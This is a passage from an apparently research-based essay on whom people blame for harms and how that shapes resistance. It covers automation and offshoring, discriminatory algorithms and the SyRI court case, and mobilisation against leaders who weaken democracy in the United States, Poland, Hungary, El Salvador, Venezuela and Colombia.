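Having managers to blame did not make participants more eager for the government to act, however. The share who wanted it to do nothing fell by six points when the managers were at fault, the smallest drop for any cause, and by 13 points when production moved to Cambodia. Incompetent managers increased demand for government action less than an impersonal change in technology did, so blame does not always strengthen such demands. Participants may have wanted to see the managers fired or sued, but the survey gave them no way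 to say so.

### What the risk of automation predicts

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for the same pattern in the 2016 American National Election Studies survey. For one question, respondents described in their own words the most important problem facing the country. Three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

Wu matched workers' descriptions of their jobs to published estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers in occupations that were easier to automate were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. This held after Wu adjusted for education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes toward other ethnic groups and their industry's exposure to imports.

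The adjusted coefficients, measured in log odds, were 0.46 for immigration and 0.32 for trade. A worker in a fully automatable job therefore had about 58 percent higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration than a similar worker whose job was at no risk, and about 38 percent higher odds on trade. The coefficient for discouraging companies from hiring abroad was 0.20, which Wu could not distinguish from zero. Seventy percent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage such hiring, so there was little variation for automation risk to explain.

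If imports threaten someone's job, that person's hostility to trade is not misattribution. Wu therefore repeated the analysis with only those workers who face little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The coefficients were 0.50 for immigration, 0.35 for trade and 0.55 for hiring abroad, and all three were statistically significant. These results are hard to explain as the workers' accurate judgments about their own jobs, though people may oppose trade because it has hurt their neighbors.

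However, none of the attitudes Wu analyzed was about whom people blamed for their insecurity. Before the adjustments, the coefficients were 0.82 for immigration and 0.75 for trade, so differences in background and outlook probably account for much of the original relationship. Other differences, such as which news programs people watched or what had happened to their towns, could account for some of the rest. Candidates also attacked trade and immigration throughout 2016, and may have persuaded workers in automatable jobs who were not worried about machines. Wu considers such rhetoric one of the reasons for misplaced blame, but a correlation cannot separate its effect from that of automation.

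### Telling people about the machines

In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether people blame foreigners because they underestimate machines, in which case better information should change their minds. Participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang says in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) that they also became no more supportive of retraining programs. She concluded that right-wing populism "is not only an economic story" and might partly reflect a feeling of threat from immigrants and foreign workers.

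These results fit poorly with two explanations. If hostility to trade came from ignorance about automation, the information should have reduced it. Wu's theory implies that anxiety about automation causes the hostility, so drawing attention to automation should have increased it. However, opposite reactions from different people might have canceled out.

Some evidence supports that last possibility. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, though only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced these concerns, but it moved people's policy demands in opposite directions, depending on what they already believed about the future of work. People may readily call automation a threat when asked,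 even if hardly anyone mentions it unprompted, as with Wu's three answers out of 3,650.

### A preference for the wrong remedy

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that voters may understand that automation takes jobs. Many want their country to be self-sufficient. To an American who holds this view, a tariff protects jobs and reduces dependence on foreigners, while limiting automation would protect jobs but hurt an industry in which the United States leads the world. She might accept that a robot took her neighbor's job and still prefer giving him unemployment benefits to restricting robots.

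They tested this on 3,154 Americans, who read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The article attributed the layoffs either to automation or to cheaper labor elsewhere, and the technology or labor was either American or foreign. In the automation versions, the new technology came either from American companies or from companies in Europe and Asia. Participants rated their agreement with three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars and rules against replacing workers with machines. Unlike the people who read about Creekstown, they could support a remedy aimed at automation itself.

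Chaudoin and Mangini then calculated what share of each person's total agreement went to each policy. When American companies had developed the technology, rules against automation received about 28 percent and unemployment benefits about 39 percent. When foreign companies had developed it, the share for rules rose 2.3 points and the share for benefits fell 2.1. The shifts are small, perhaps partly because many participants read carelessly. Only 63 percent could later pick out the right cause of the layoffs from four options. But the result suggests that people object more to automation when foreign companies developed the technology. Chaudoin and Mangini predicted that an influx of foreign technology, perhaps from China, could lead American nationalists to support limits on automation in general, including American technology.

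Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, also think that an economic shock's political effect depends on whether foreigners are involved. Their 3,505 American participants imagined that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, adopting new technology or going bankrupt. They then rated how well different kinds of politician would prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised the ratings of politicians who would use force, ignore rules or help local people at others' expense by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. New technology had almost no effect. The reaction to offshoring came mainly from people who believed most of the workers it displaced were white.

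Of the studies on job loss, this one comes closest to testing the argument about the missing opponent, and it offers modest support. The number of layoffs was the same, but participants were more open to drastic measures when an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers, stood to gain. The company's owners also gain from automation, but participants evidently did not react to them in the same way.

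*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023), a later survey experiment, also offers an explanation other than simple mistaken blame. Americans generally like technology, even though they worry that it will replace workers. Wu argues that they therefore try to protect workers by supporting restrictions on outsiders instead, which they think will improve wages and job prospects. These people have not necessarily misunderstood the cause, though they may be wrong about how much the restrictions would help.

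Not everyone who fears automation turns against foreigners. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Kuo et al., 2021) found little support overall for slowing the adoption of technology at work, though people who were worried about technology did favor slowing it. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) summarizes an experiment in which fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. Planning to join a union is weaker evidence of mobilization than joining one, but it shows an intention to act with others that doesn't depend on blaming foreigners.

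### How news reports move blame

Brutger and Guisinger's experiment on General Motors plant closings shows that one news report can easily change whom people blame. About 6,000 Americans and Canadians took part in the summer of 2020. Among those who read only that the company was closing plants, 41 percent blamed its management, 32 percent government policy and 27 percent something else.

Other participants read the same announcement with an explanation attached. The share who blamed the government rose by 27 points among those who read that new tariffs had made steel and aluminum more expensive, and by 16 points among those who read that lower tariffs had let in more foreign cars. Both explanations also reduced blame for General Motors, though they imply opposite policies. An explanation citing the pandemic, which has no culprit, reduced blame for the company by 12 points without increasing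 blame for the government.

People's policy preferences changed much less. The two tariff stories moved opinions on trade by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, in opposite directions, and none of the explanations affected support for unemployment benefits or retraining. Persuading people to blame someone new may therefore do little to change which policies they support. The results also suggest that companies have a strong incentive to explain layoffs when they announce them, since almost any explanation seems to help them.

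### Too little resistance and misplaced resistance

Even a campaign that wins its demands may leave the cause of a harm untouched. In 2016 the furnace maker Carrier planned to move production from Indianapolis to Mexico, which would have eliminated 1,400 American jobs. Trump attacked the plan throughout his presidential campaign, and after winning he took credit at the factory for a deal to keep production there. Days later Greg Hayes, the head of Carrier's parent company, told CNBC that the company would invest $16 million in the factory and automate it to reduce costs, which he said would ultimately mean fewer jobs.

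The workers in Indianapolis had public attention and political will behind them, unlike the unpaid workers in Russia, most of whom never joined a protest. The Carrier campaign would count as a success if resistance were judged by the size of crowds or the number of speeches, but it did nothing about automation and may have given the company another reason to pursue it. Misplaced resistance can also be worse than none, because it can hurt people who are wrongly accused and it allows politicians to claim that they have solved the problem.

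People who blame the wrong cause can still support a useful remedy. Unemployment benefits help a worker whether she lost her job because of automation, foreign competition or bad management. A union can bargain over new machines even if its members joined because they were angry about imports.

According to the argument from the missing opponent, resistance to gradual disempowerment would be relatively weak. The research on job loss suggests that people might instead resist strongly but demand tariffs, limits on immigration or financial compensation. Compensation would be a better remedy for unemployment than for disempowerment, because a monthly payment could replace a worker's lost wages but not her lost influence over the state.

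## Blame when a machine makes the decision

In the layoff experiments, machines replaced workers, but a manager had decided to buy the machines. Blame becomes harder to assign when software decides who gets a job interview or a visit from a fraud inspector.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the usual rule for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The rule is based on control, because it is unfair to blame people for events they could not predict or influence.

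Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and has learned from its own video images which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that caused the accident. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle was using what it had learned after landing. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He expected the gap to widen, because machines that learn by trial and error will sometimes make errors, and he did not think society could realistically give them up.

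The responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias feared. In another of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, but Matthias conceded in a footnote that the company might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. Similarly, an employer may not have chosen to reject a particular applicant, but someone there chose the software that did, and could have tested it first.

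### The moral crumple zone

While Matthias asked whom it is fair to blame, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines whom people actually blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

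Elish also discussed a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she had not written the software that failed to recognize the pedestrian in time, and federal investigators also criticized Uber's safety procedures.

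The same accident can involve both a responsibility gap, where there is no culprit, and a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on a misleading one. This can happen when people who cannot find a real culprit blame whoever was sitting closest. A safety driver is a poor opponent for a campaign because she can't change the software or take the cars off the road.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) measured how angry people get when a machine treats someone unfairly. Its eight studies, with nearly 4,000 participants, were inspired by a hiring program that Amazon scrapped because it penalized women's résumés. In most of the studies, participants read about a fictional company, AeonTech, that hired almost no women because the first stage of its hiring process rated them lower than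 men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated the applicants, and others that an algorithm had.

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company, before they heard about the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish, when comparing two companies | 54 | 60 |
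| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

Bigman and colleagues called the 12-point drop in the first row, about 0.4 standard deviations, an "algorithmic outrage deficit". Their first 240 participants had shown no clear difference, so they registered a plan to recruit more and ended up with about 800. Five further studies, some about race or age, found the same pattern. The difference was smallest, at 0.26 standard deviations, in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. People were still fairly outraged at the algorithm, with a score of 61 out of 100.

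Perceived motive seems to explain the drop in outrage. Participants rated the algorithm's prejudice at 59 and the specialist's at 75, and the difference in outrage disappeared after adjustment for these ratings. This fits appraisal theory, since the harm to the women was the same in both versions.

Outrage at the company matters more for protest than outrage at the software, because a campaign can act against a company, but the results for the company are less clear. People disliked AeonTech's use of an algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. Once they knew, they were about equally outraged at the company whether or not it had used an algorithm, since the five-point difference in the table was not statistically significant. When participants compared two companies side by side, however, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly.

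A smaller study of 155 Norwegian technology workers also found slightly less outrage at an algorithm than at a person, especially among those who said they knew a lot about AI. But the workers were about as likely in both cases to want the company to apologize, investigate and try to hire more women. A sample that small could easily have missed a modest difference.

The largest gap in the table is in legal liability. The participants in that study, all men, read that the applicants had to show intentional prejudice, so it is not surprising that they found less of it in an algorithm. American law also allows claims against hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage women, but the study did not cover such claims.

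### Who made the algorithm

People were more outraged at an algorithm when they read that its makers were sexist. In another of the eight studies, participants imagined that a program called CompNet had discriminated against women at Amazon. Some read that it came from a company founded and run by men, where 95 percent of the programmers were men, women earned less, and the workplace was known to be hostile to them. These participants rated their outrage at 5.83 on a seven-point scale, about the same as those who read about a human recruiter (5.85). Outrage was 5.52 when the description left out the makers, and 4.96 when it said the program came from a company run by women that paid men and women equally.

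The description of the programmers moved the harm closer to what Stone called an intentional cause, although it included no claim that they had made the program sexist on purpose. Bigman and colleagues acknowledged that participants may simply have been angry about a sexist company. A campaign could use the anger under either explanation, but the result also implies that a company with a good reputation will provoke less outrage for the same harm.

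Making the machine itself seem more human did not increase outrage. Participants thought the algorithm more prejudiced when they read that it formed its own tastes and opinions than when they read that it was a mathematical tool (60 against 46 out of 100), but their outrage was 52 in both cases. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) suggests that human-like traits can even reduce employees' negative reactions to management software that breaks a promise. A campaign that wants to provoke outrage would probably do better to describe the people who built a system than to portray the system as a villain.

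### Contrary findings and later studies

One of the same researchers later co-wrote a conference poster with the opposite result, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. The published summary does not describe the scenarios, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Beliefs about algorithms may have changed, or may depend heavily on wording.

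Judgments of an algorithm may also depend on whom people compare it with. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions than in those decisions, even when the algorithms' decisions were identical to theirs. But they saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithms'. People may therefore think an algorithm is more biased than they are, but no more biased than a stranger who might make the decision instead.

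Recent work in China supports the original finding. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to discrimination by education, age and gender. In all three cases, people reacted less strongly when an AI system discriminated than when a human did. For gender, the average scores were 4.49 for AI and 5.28 for a human. The gap between AI and human was roughly twice as large for participants' feelings and moral behavior scores as for their moral judgments. This is a bad sign for mobilization, because van Zomeren and colleagues found that feelings about injustice predict collective action better than opinions about it do. However, a questionnaire score for behavior is weak evidence of whether people would protest.

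The blame deficit may disappear when the decision-maker is a public body. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They assigned more responsibility when the organization had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had, so a government might escape some blame by buying its software.

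Dutch people may be unusually alert to this kind of harm. In the childcare benefits scandal, the country's tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a risk model that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021), which studied civil servants shortly afterwards, suggests that the scandal had made officials more aware of algorithmic bias. It may have had the same effect on citizens.

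### The user, the developer or the AI system

Most of these experiments measured how much people blamed one party. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, instead asked 815 Americans to rank three parties from most to least responsible for a series of harms. On average, participants ranked the user as most responsible (average rank about 1.8), followed by the developer or deployer (about 2.0) and the AI system (about 2.2).

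These differences are small, since random answers would have given each party an average of 2. The choice of scenarios also affected the result. The user was the natural one to blame in two of them, where a student copied a wrong answer from an AI system into his homework and somebody deliberately used AI to spread misinformation. In a third, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong allergy information that nearly killed her, but the restaurant could count as either the user or the deployer. None of the scenarios involved a person whom software had turned down for a job or a benefit, so the user may not rank first in blame for such decisions.

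Participants read articles about AI before ranking the parties a second time. Their answers differed little whether or not the articles used human-like language. Another 97 participants, who read warnings about catastrophic risks, came to think much worse of AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less, but the evidence favored little or no change in how they ranked users and developers. At least in the short term, people can become more alarmed about AI without becoming surer whom to blame.

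### SyRI and the Dutch state

A Dutch court case shows how people can successfully oppose an automated system. In 2014, Dutch law authorized SyRI (System Risk Indication), a tool for detecting welfare and tax fraud. At the request of cities and other public bodies, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment combined government records on an area's residents, such as their taxes, benefits, debts and housing. A secret risk model then picked out people for inspectors to investigate.

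SyRI did not itself cut anyone's benefits, which made the harm hard to see. Officials used it only in poor neighborhoods, so it exposed residents there to suspicion that people in richer areas escaped. It also intruded on the privacy of everyone whose records it combined, including those it never flagged. But the government did not routinely tell people that the model had flagged them, so most of them had no event to be angry about.

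Established organizations did most of the mobilizing. In 2018 a coalition of human rights and privacy groups and two well-known writers sued, and the FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, joined them. They ran a publicity campaign whose name meant roughly "suspect from the start". In Rotterdam the union helped organize residents of two targeted neighborhoods, and the mayor ended the city's project in 2019.

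Parliament had authorized SyRI and a ministry ran it, so the coalition had a clear defendant and sued the Dutch state. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but found that this law did not strike a fair balance with privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

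The presence of a responsible ministry probably did more to make this campaign possible than outrage at the machine did. The coalition sued before many residents had heard of SyRI, and a lawsuit depends more on having a defendant than on having public support. The court had to decide only whether the state had justified the intrusion, not whether the model or its designers were prejudiced. The lack of a motive therefore did not weaken the case, though a similar lack made participants in the AeonTech study less willing to find the company liable.

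Outrage still played a part, since the protests in Rotterdam put pressure on the city and kept the issue in the news. Knowing which ministry is responsible also does not guarantee quick success. Parents in the childcare benefits scandal knew that the tax authority was accusing them, but they struggled for years to get redress, and the government did not resign over the affair until January 2021.

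A case like the one against SyRI would be harder to bring if nobody had decided to build the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical welfare system in which "implicit social scoring" emerges from the way AI agents interact. Campaigners could still sue the ministry in charge of benefits, but they would first have to prove that the scores existed, and they would have no law on scoring to challenge.

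## How far democratic backsliding supplies a visible opponent

The second step of the argument from the missing opponent is that democratic backsliding usually gives people someone to blame. A president who packs a court is easier to identify than whoever is responsible for a welfare system that scores people by accident, but an identifiable leader is not enough to support the argument.

Citizens can know who is weakening their institutions and still not blame that person or unite against them. Suppose a mayor signs an order on television abolishing her city's audit office, so every resident knows who did it. Many may still not blame her, because they think the auditors wasted money. Even if most residents do blame her, they may not act together. The landlords' association and the tenants' union could both be furious and still refuse to campaign together. She becomes a unifying opponent only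 if groups like these put their quarrels aside to reverse her decision or remove her.

### No Kings and the 2026 midterms

The recent American protests against President Donald Trump come close to fitting the argument. Organizers called them "No Kings", a slogan aimed at one man's power. The Crowd Counting Consortium estimated in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that between 2 and 4.8 million people took part on 14 June 2025. Organizers claimed nearly 7 million for the second round on 18 October, though *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever* (Morris, 2025) gave a median estimate of 5 million. Organizers claimed 8 million for the third round, on 28 March 2026.

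Researchers from American University surveyed 348 people at the October protest in Washington, D.C. Eighty percent cited Trump as a reason for coming and 74 percent cited immigration, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025). By March the United States was at war with Iran, and the share of Washington protesters who cited peace had risen from 43 to 73 percent. The Cause's *No Kings protesters are firing up a movement built to win*, an activist newsletter, reports that they still cited Trump and immigration about as often as before. A single opponent may help a movement absorb a new grievance, because people with different complaints can all direct them at the same person.

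The coalition was narrower than the size of the crowds suggests. Nearly 90 percent of the October participants placed themselves on the political left. The survey may overstate that share, since Washington votes overwhelmingly Democratic. Harvard's Ash Center also found that the protests had reached deeper into Trump-voting areas than at almost any point in Trump's first term, but the protesters in those areas may have been mainly local Democrats.

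Far more people blamed the president than protested. In Indivisible's *National Survey on No Kings 3 Protests* (2026), a poll of 3,000 registered voters conducted for the organizers, 57 percent agreed that the president was exceeding his constitutional limits. Among those who had taken part in the March protest, 68 percent cited presidential overreach as a main reason and 43 percent cited protecting democratic institutions. Some respondents probably exaggerated their involvement, because the 7 percent who said they had attended in person would amount to about 12 million people, 50 percent more than the organizers claimed.

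For the fourth No Kings day, on 17 October 2026, organizers planned more than 3,000 events to encourage early voting. The crowds were "vastly smaller", according to *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls* (Froomkin, 2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The winners included democratic socialists, as well as moderates who won Senate seats in states Trump had carried. Mesa expected them to fight over what the party stands for, so a shared opponent may unite a coalition whose members don't agree on a program.

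Opposition to Trump only partly explains the result. About four in ten voters told the Associated Press that they meant their vote to oppose him, and about as many said he was not a factor, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Roughly half called the cost of living and government corruption crucial. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

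*How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Bangor Daily News, 2026) reports that voters also blamed inflation on Trump's economic policies and weak congressional oversight. A prominent leader can evidently attract blame for a diffuse harm such as inflation as well as for his own decrees. But Trump was just as prominent in 2024, when he won the popular vote less than four years after trying to overturn an election he had lost.

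### Three opposition lists in Poland

Polish protesters often targeted a party instead of a person. Law and Justice (PiS) took control of the Constitutional Tribunal after winning the 2015 election, and later gave politicians more influence over the appointment and discipline of judges. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, was widely considered the most powerful man in the country, but he held no government post for most of the next eight years. Prime ministers and a president from his camp signed the measures. One popular slogan was eight asterisks, which stood for an obscene phrase about PiS.

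Some of the largest protests came in 2020, after the Tribunal banned nearly all abortions. Many people who had not protested when PiS took over the court did so when its judges made a decision that could affect their own lives. They may not have seen the takeover as harming them.

In June 2023 the opposition leader Donald Tusk led a march in Warsaw that city officials put at half a million people. Turnout in the October election was 74.4 percent, the highest since the end of communism. The governing party, PiS, came first with 35.4 percent of the vote, but three opposition lists together won 53.7 percent and 248 of the 460 seats. The three lists ranged from the left to agrarian conservatives and disagreed on issues including abortion. Because they ran separately, voters who disliked Tusk could oppose the government without voting for him.

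### Sixteen years of Viktor Orbán

Hungary is a better test because its leader stayed the same while the results changed. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010. They then wrote a new constitution and redrew the electoral districts. Orbán was prime minister throughout, and his critics attacked him by name.

| Election | Fidesz votes | Fidesz seats | Strongest rival | Rival's votes |
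|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53% | 68% | Socialists | 19% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | Left-wing alliance | 26% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | Jobbik | 19% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | United opposition | 34% |
| 2026 | 39% | 26% | Tisza | 53% |

In 2014 Fidesz lost about eight percentage points but kept its two-thirds majority, helped by new electoral rules and an opposition split between the left and Jobbik, then a far-right party. For 2022 six parties, including a more moderate Jobbik, formed a single list, though they had little in common except the wish to remove Orbán. The list won 34 percent of the vote. The same parties had won about 46 percent between them when they ran separately four years earlier, so party leaders can unite against an opponent without bringing all their voters along. The alliance might have done better in another year, because Russia had invaded Ukraine weeks before the election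 and Orbán presented himself as the safer choice.

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member who had taken over the then relatively unknown Tisza party in July 2024, won the 2026 election (DW, 2026). On 12 April Tisza won 53.18 percent of the vote to 38.61 percent for Fidesz and its ally (CGTN, 2026). Turnout was a record 79.6 percent, and Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats (bne IntelliNews, *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*, 2026).

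Orbán's visibility cannot explain this change, because he had been just as visible in the four elections he won. Voters may have blamed him more, since Hungary had gone through very high inflation and then a stagnant economy. But the alternative had also changed, because disappointed conservatives could now vote for a conservative who knew Fidesz from the inside and led a single party rather than a six-party alliance.

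After the count, Magyar called on President Tamás Sulyok to resign, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. During the campaign, he had promised to dismiss officials Orbán had placed in supposedly independent institutions. Voters could remove Orbán in a day, but he had many lesser-known appointees, and removing them required a large parliamentary majority.

### A popular leader in El Salvador

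Nayib Bukele, president of El Salvador since 2019, is highly visible. He once called himself the coolest dictator in the world in his Twitter biography. On 1 May 2021, a new legislature controlled by his party dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The replacement judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, though the constitution appeared to forbid it. He won about 85 percent of the vote in February 2024, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025.

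Thousands of Salvadorans protested in September 2021, but most of the country did not join them. The official count of murders fell from about 2,400 in 2019 to 154 in 2023. By then the police had used emergency powers to arrest some 75,000 people, many on very little evidence. Some people may have been afraid to criticize Bukele to a pollster, but fear is unlikely to explain so large a majority in a secret ballot. Many voters saw the gangs as the opponent and Bukele as the one fighting them.

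In *How Oppositions Fight Back* (2023), the political scientist Laura Gamboa explains the speed of El Salvador's backsliding differently. She argues that legal opposition depends on strong support for democracy at home and abroad, and that Bukele's democratic façade met with apathy. But many Salvadorans were not apathetic; they knew what Bukele was doing and had a strong reason to support him.

### How legal methods spread the blame

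Bukele took credit for his policies, but judges ended the ban on re-election, so he did not have to take responsibility for that. When leaders weaken democracy by legal means, other people often sign the important documents. In Poland, Kaczyński's allies signed the laws. In Colombia, a committee of supporters collected signatures for a referendum to let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, so the proposal reached Congress as a request from citizens.

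Each measure may also have an innocent explanation. A government can present a strict voter identification law as a defense against fraud, or new district boundaries as a correction to unfair old ones. The harm may become clear only when citizens consider several measures together, and by then different officials have approved each one. This resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, except that one leader may have coordinated the officials.

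Voters may also be unable to punish the person they blame. On election night in 2026, Trump pointed out that he was not on the ballot, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Voters who wanted to punish him could only vote against his allies.

### Voters who forgive their own side

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested how many voters would abandon a candidate for undemocratic conduct. They modeled the satisfaction of voter *i* with candidate *j* as

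*u* = −Σ α(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² − δ*M*ⱼ

The first term grows more negative as the candidate's policies move away from what the voter wants, and α is the weight she gives each issue. *M* is higher for a more undemocratic candidate, and δ is how much she cares about *M*. Suppose *M* is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for a democratic one, and δ is 2. A voter who prefers the undemocratic candidate's policies by 1 point will switch to his rival, but one who prefers them by 5 points will stay with him. The model predicts that polarized voters will forgive more undemocratic behavior, even if they value democracy as much as everyone else.

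In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans took part in an experiment based on this model. Each made 16 choices between two imaginary state legislative candidates whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. In seven of the choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. The descriptions avoided loaded words such as "gerrymandering".

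In Graham and Svolik's study, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent. The loss was only 3.5 points when they limited the comparison to combinations of party and policy that are usual in real elections. When the two candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of participants chose their own party's candidate if both candidates were democratic, and 54.8 percent did so if their party's candidate was undemocratic. This means that only about 13 percent of the party's supporters defected.

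Participants punished candidates most severely for proposing to prosecute journalists, by 16.1 points. Candidates lost 10.5 points for ruling by executive order, a form of executive aggrandizement, which was less than they lost for cheating on taxes or for having extramarital affairs. Ignorance does not explain this leniency, because one to three weeks earlier the vast majority of participants had correctly identified these practices as undemocratic.

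A real election gave similar results. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate Greg Gianforte assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare the shift in mail votes since the previous election with the shift in election-day votes. Only politically moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, who won by about six points.

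Participants in the experiment could see who was responsible, and most recognized the acts as undemocratic, yet most supporters stayed loyal. This is strong evidence that a visible leader does not automatically become an opponent to his own side. But Graham and Svolik measured defection, not protest. The people most likely to march against a leader would never have voted for him, and his conduct may make them very angry. A loss of 3.5 points could also decide a close race.

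In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik says the results make it less surprising that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela. Hungarian voters did eventually remove theirs, after many of them found another conservative, Magyar, to vote for. In the model's terms, voters gave up less by defecting once Magyar was an option.

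### A hated president and a popular one

Opponents can also harm themselves by concentrating on a leader they hate. *Opposition at the Margins* (Gamboa 2017) compares Hugo Chávez in Venezuela with Uribe in Colombia. Both tried to weaken the courts and legislature and to stay in office longer, and both called their critics enemies of the state. Chávez succeeded even though, in his early years, he was less popular than Uribe.

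Gamboa attributes the difference to what the presidents' opponents did. She calls a goal radical if it means removing an elected president before his term ends, and moderate if it means blocking his plans. Opponents can pursue either goal through institutions such as courts, Congress and elections, or outside them through strikes, protests, boycotts and coups. She argues that pursuing a radical goal outside institutions is dangerous because it makes the opposition look undemocratic and gives the president an excuse for repression.

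In April 2002 Venezuelan opposition leaders turned a huge march against Chávez into a coup, which collapsed within two days. His approval rating rose from 35 percent in February to 45 percent by June, and by September roughly 200 military officers had lost their posts or rank. The opposition then called a general strike to force him out, which lost it support among moderates and gave him grounds to dismiss about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. When the opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, his supporters won every seat, though polls suggested it could have won about 30 percent of them. The average time to pass a government bill fell from 217 days before the boycott to 37 days afterwards.

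Colombia's opposition had only about a quarter of the seats in Congress, and Uribe remained very popular. When his supporters proposed the referendum on a third term in 2008, opposition legislators tried to delay it. They demanded roll-call votes on almost everything and even requested and voted on a minute of silence for a dead colleague. The bill took over a year to pass, and during that time they gathered evidence that the signature campaign had broken spending limits. The Constitutional Court used this evidence to strike down the referendum three months before the 2010 election, and Uribe left office.

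Two countries are not enough to establish a general rule. Rising oil prices helped Chávez, who spent the money on social programs, and a military coup is very different from a march. Ecuador's protesters had a radical goal in 2005 and succeeded. Gamboa does not reject protest, and she says in the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela’s democratic collapse* that combining institutional and other strategies would probably be more powerful. But her comparison shows that the angrier opposition can lose. Uribe's opponents stopped him without persuading most Colombians to blame him, partly because they fought a particular bill instead of trying to oust him.

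### Elections, parties, courts and removal from office

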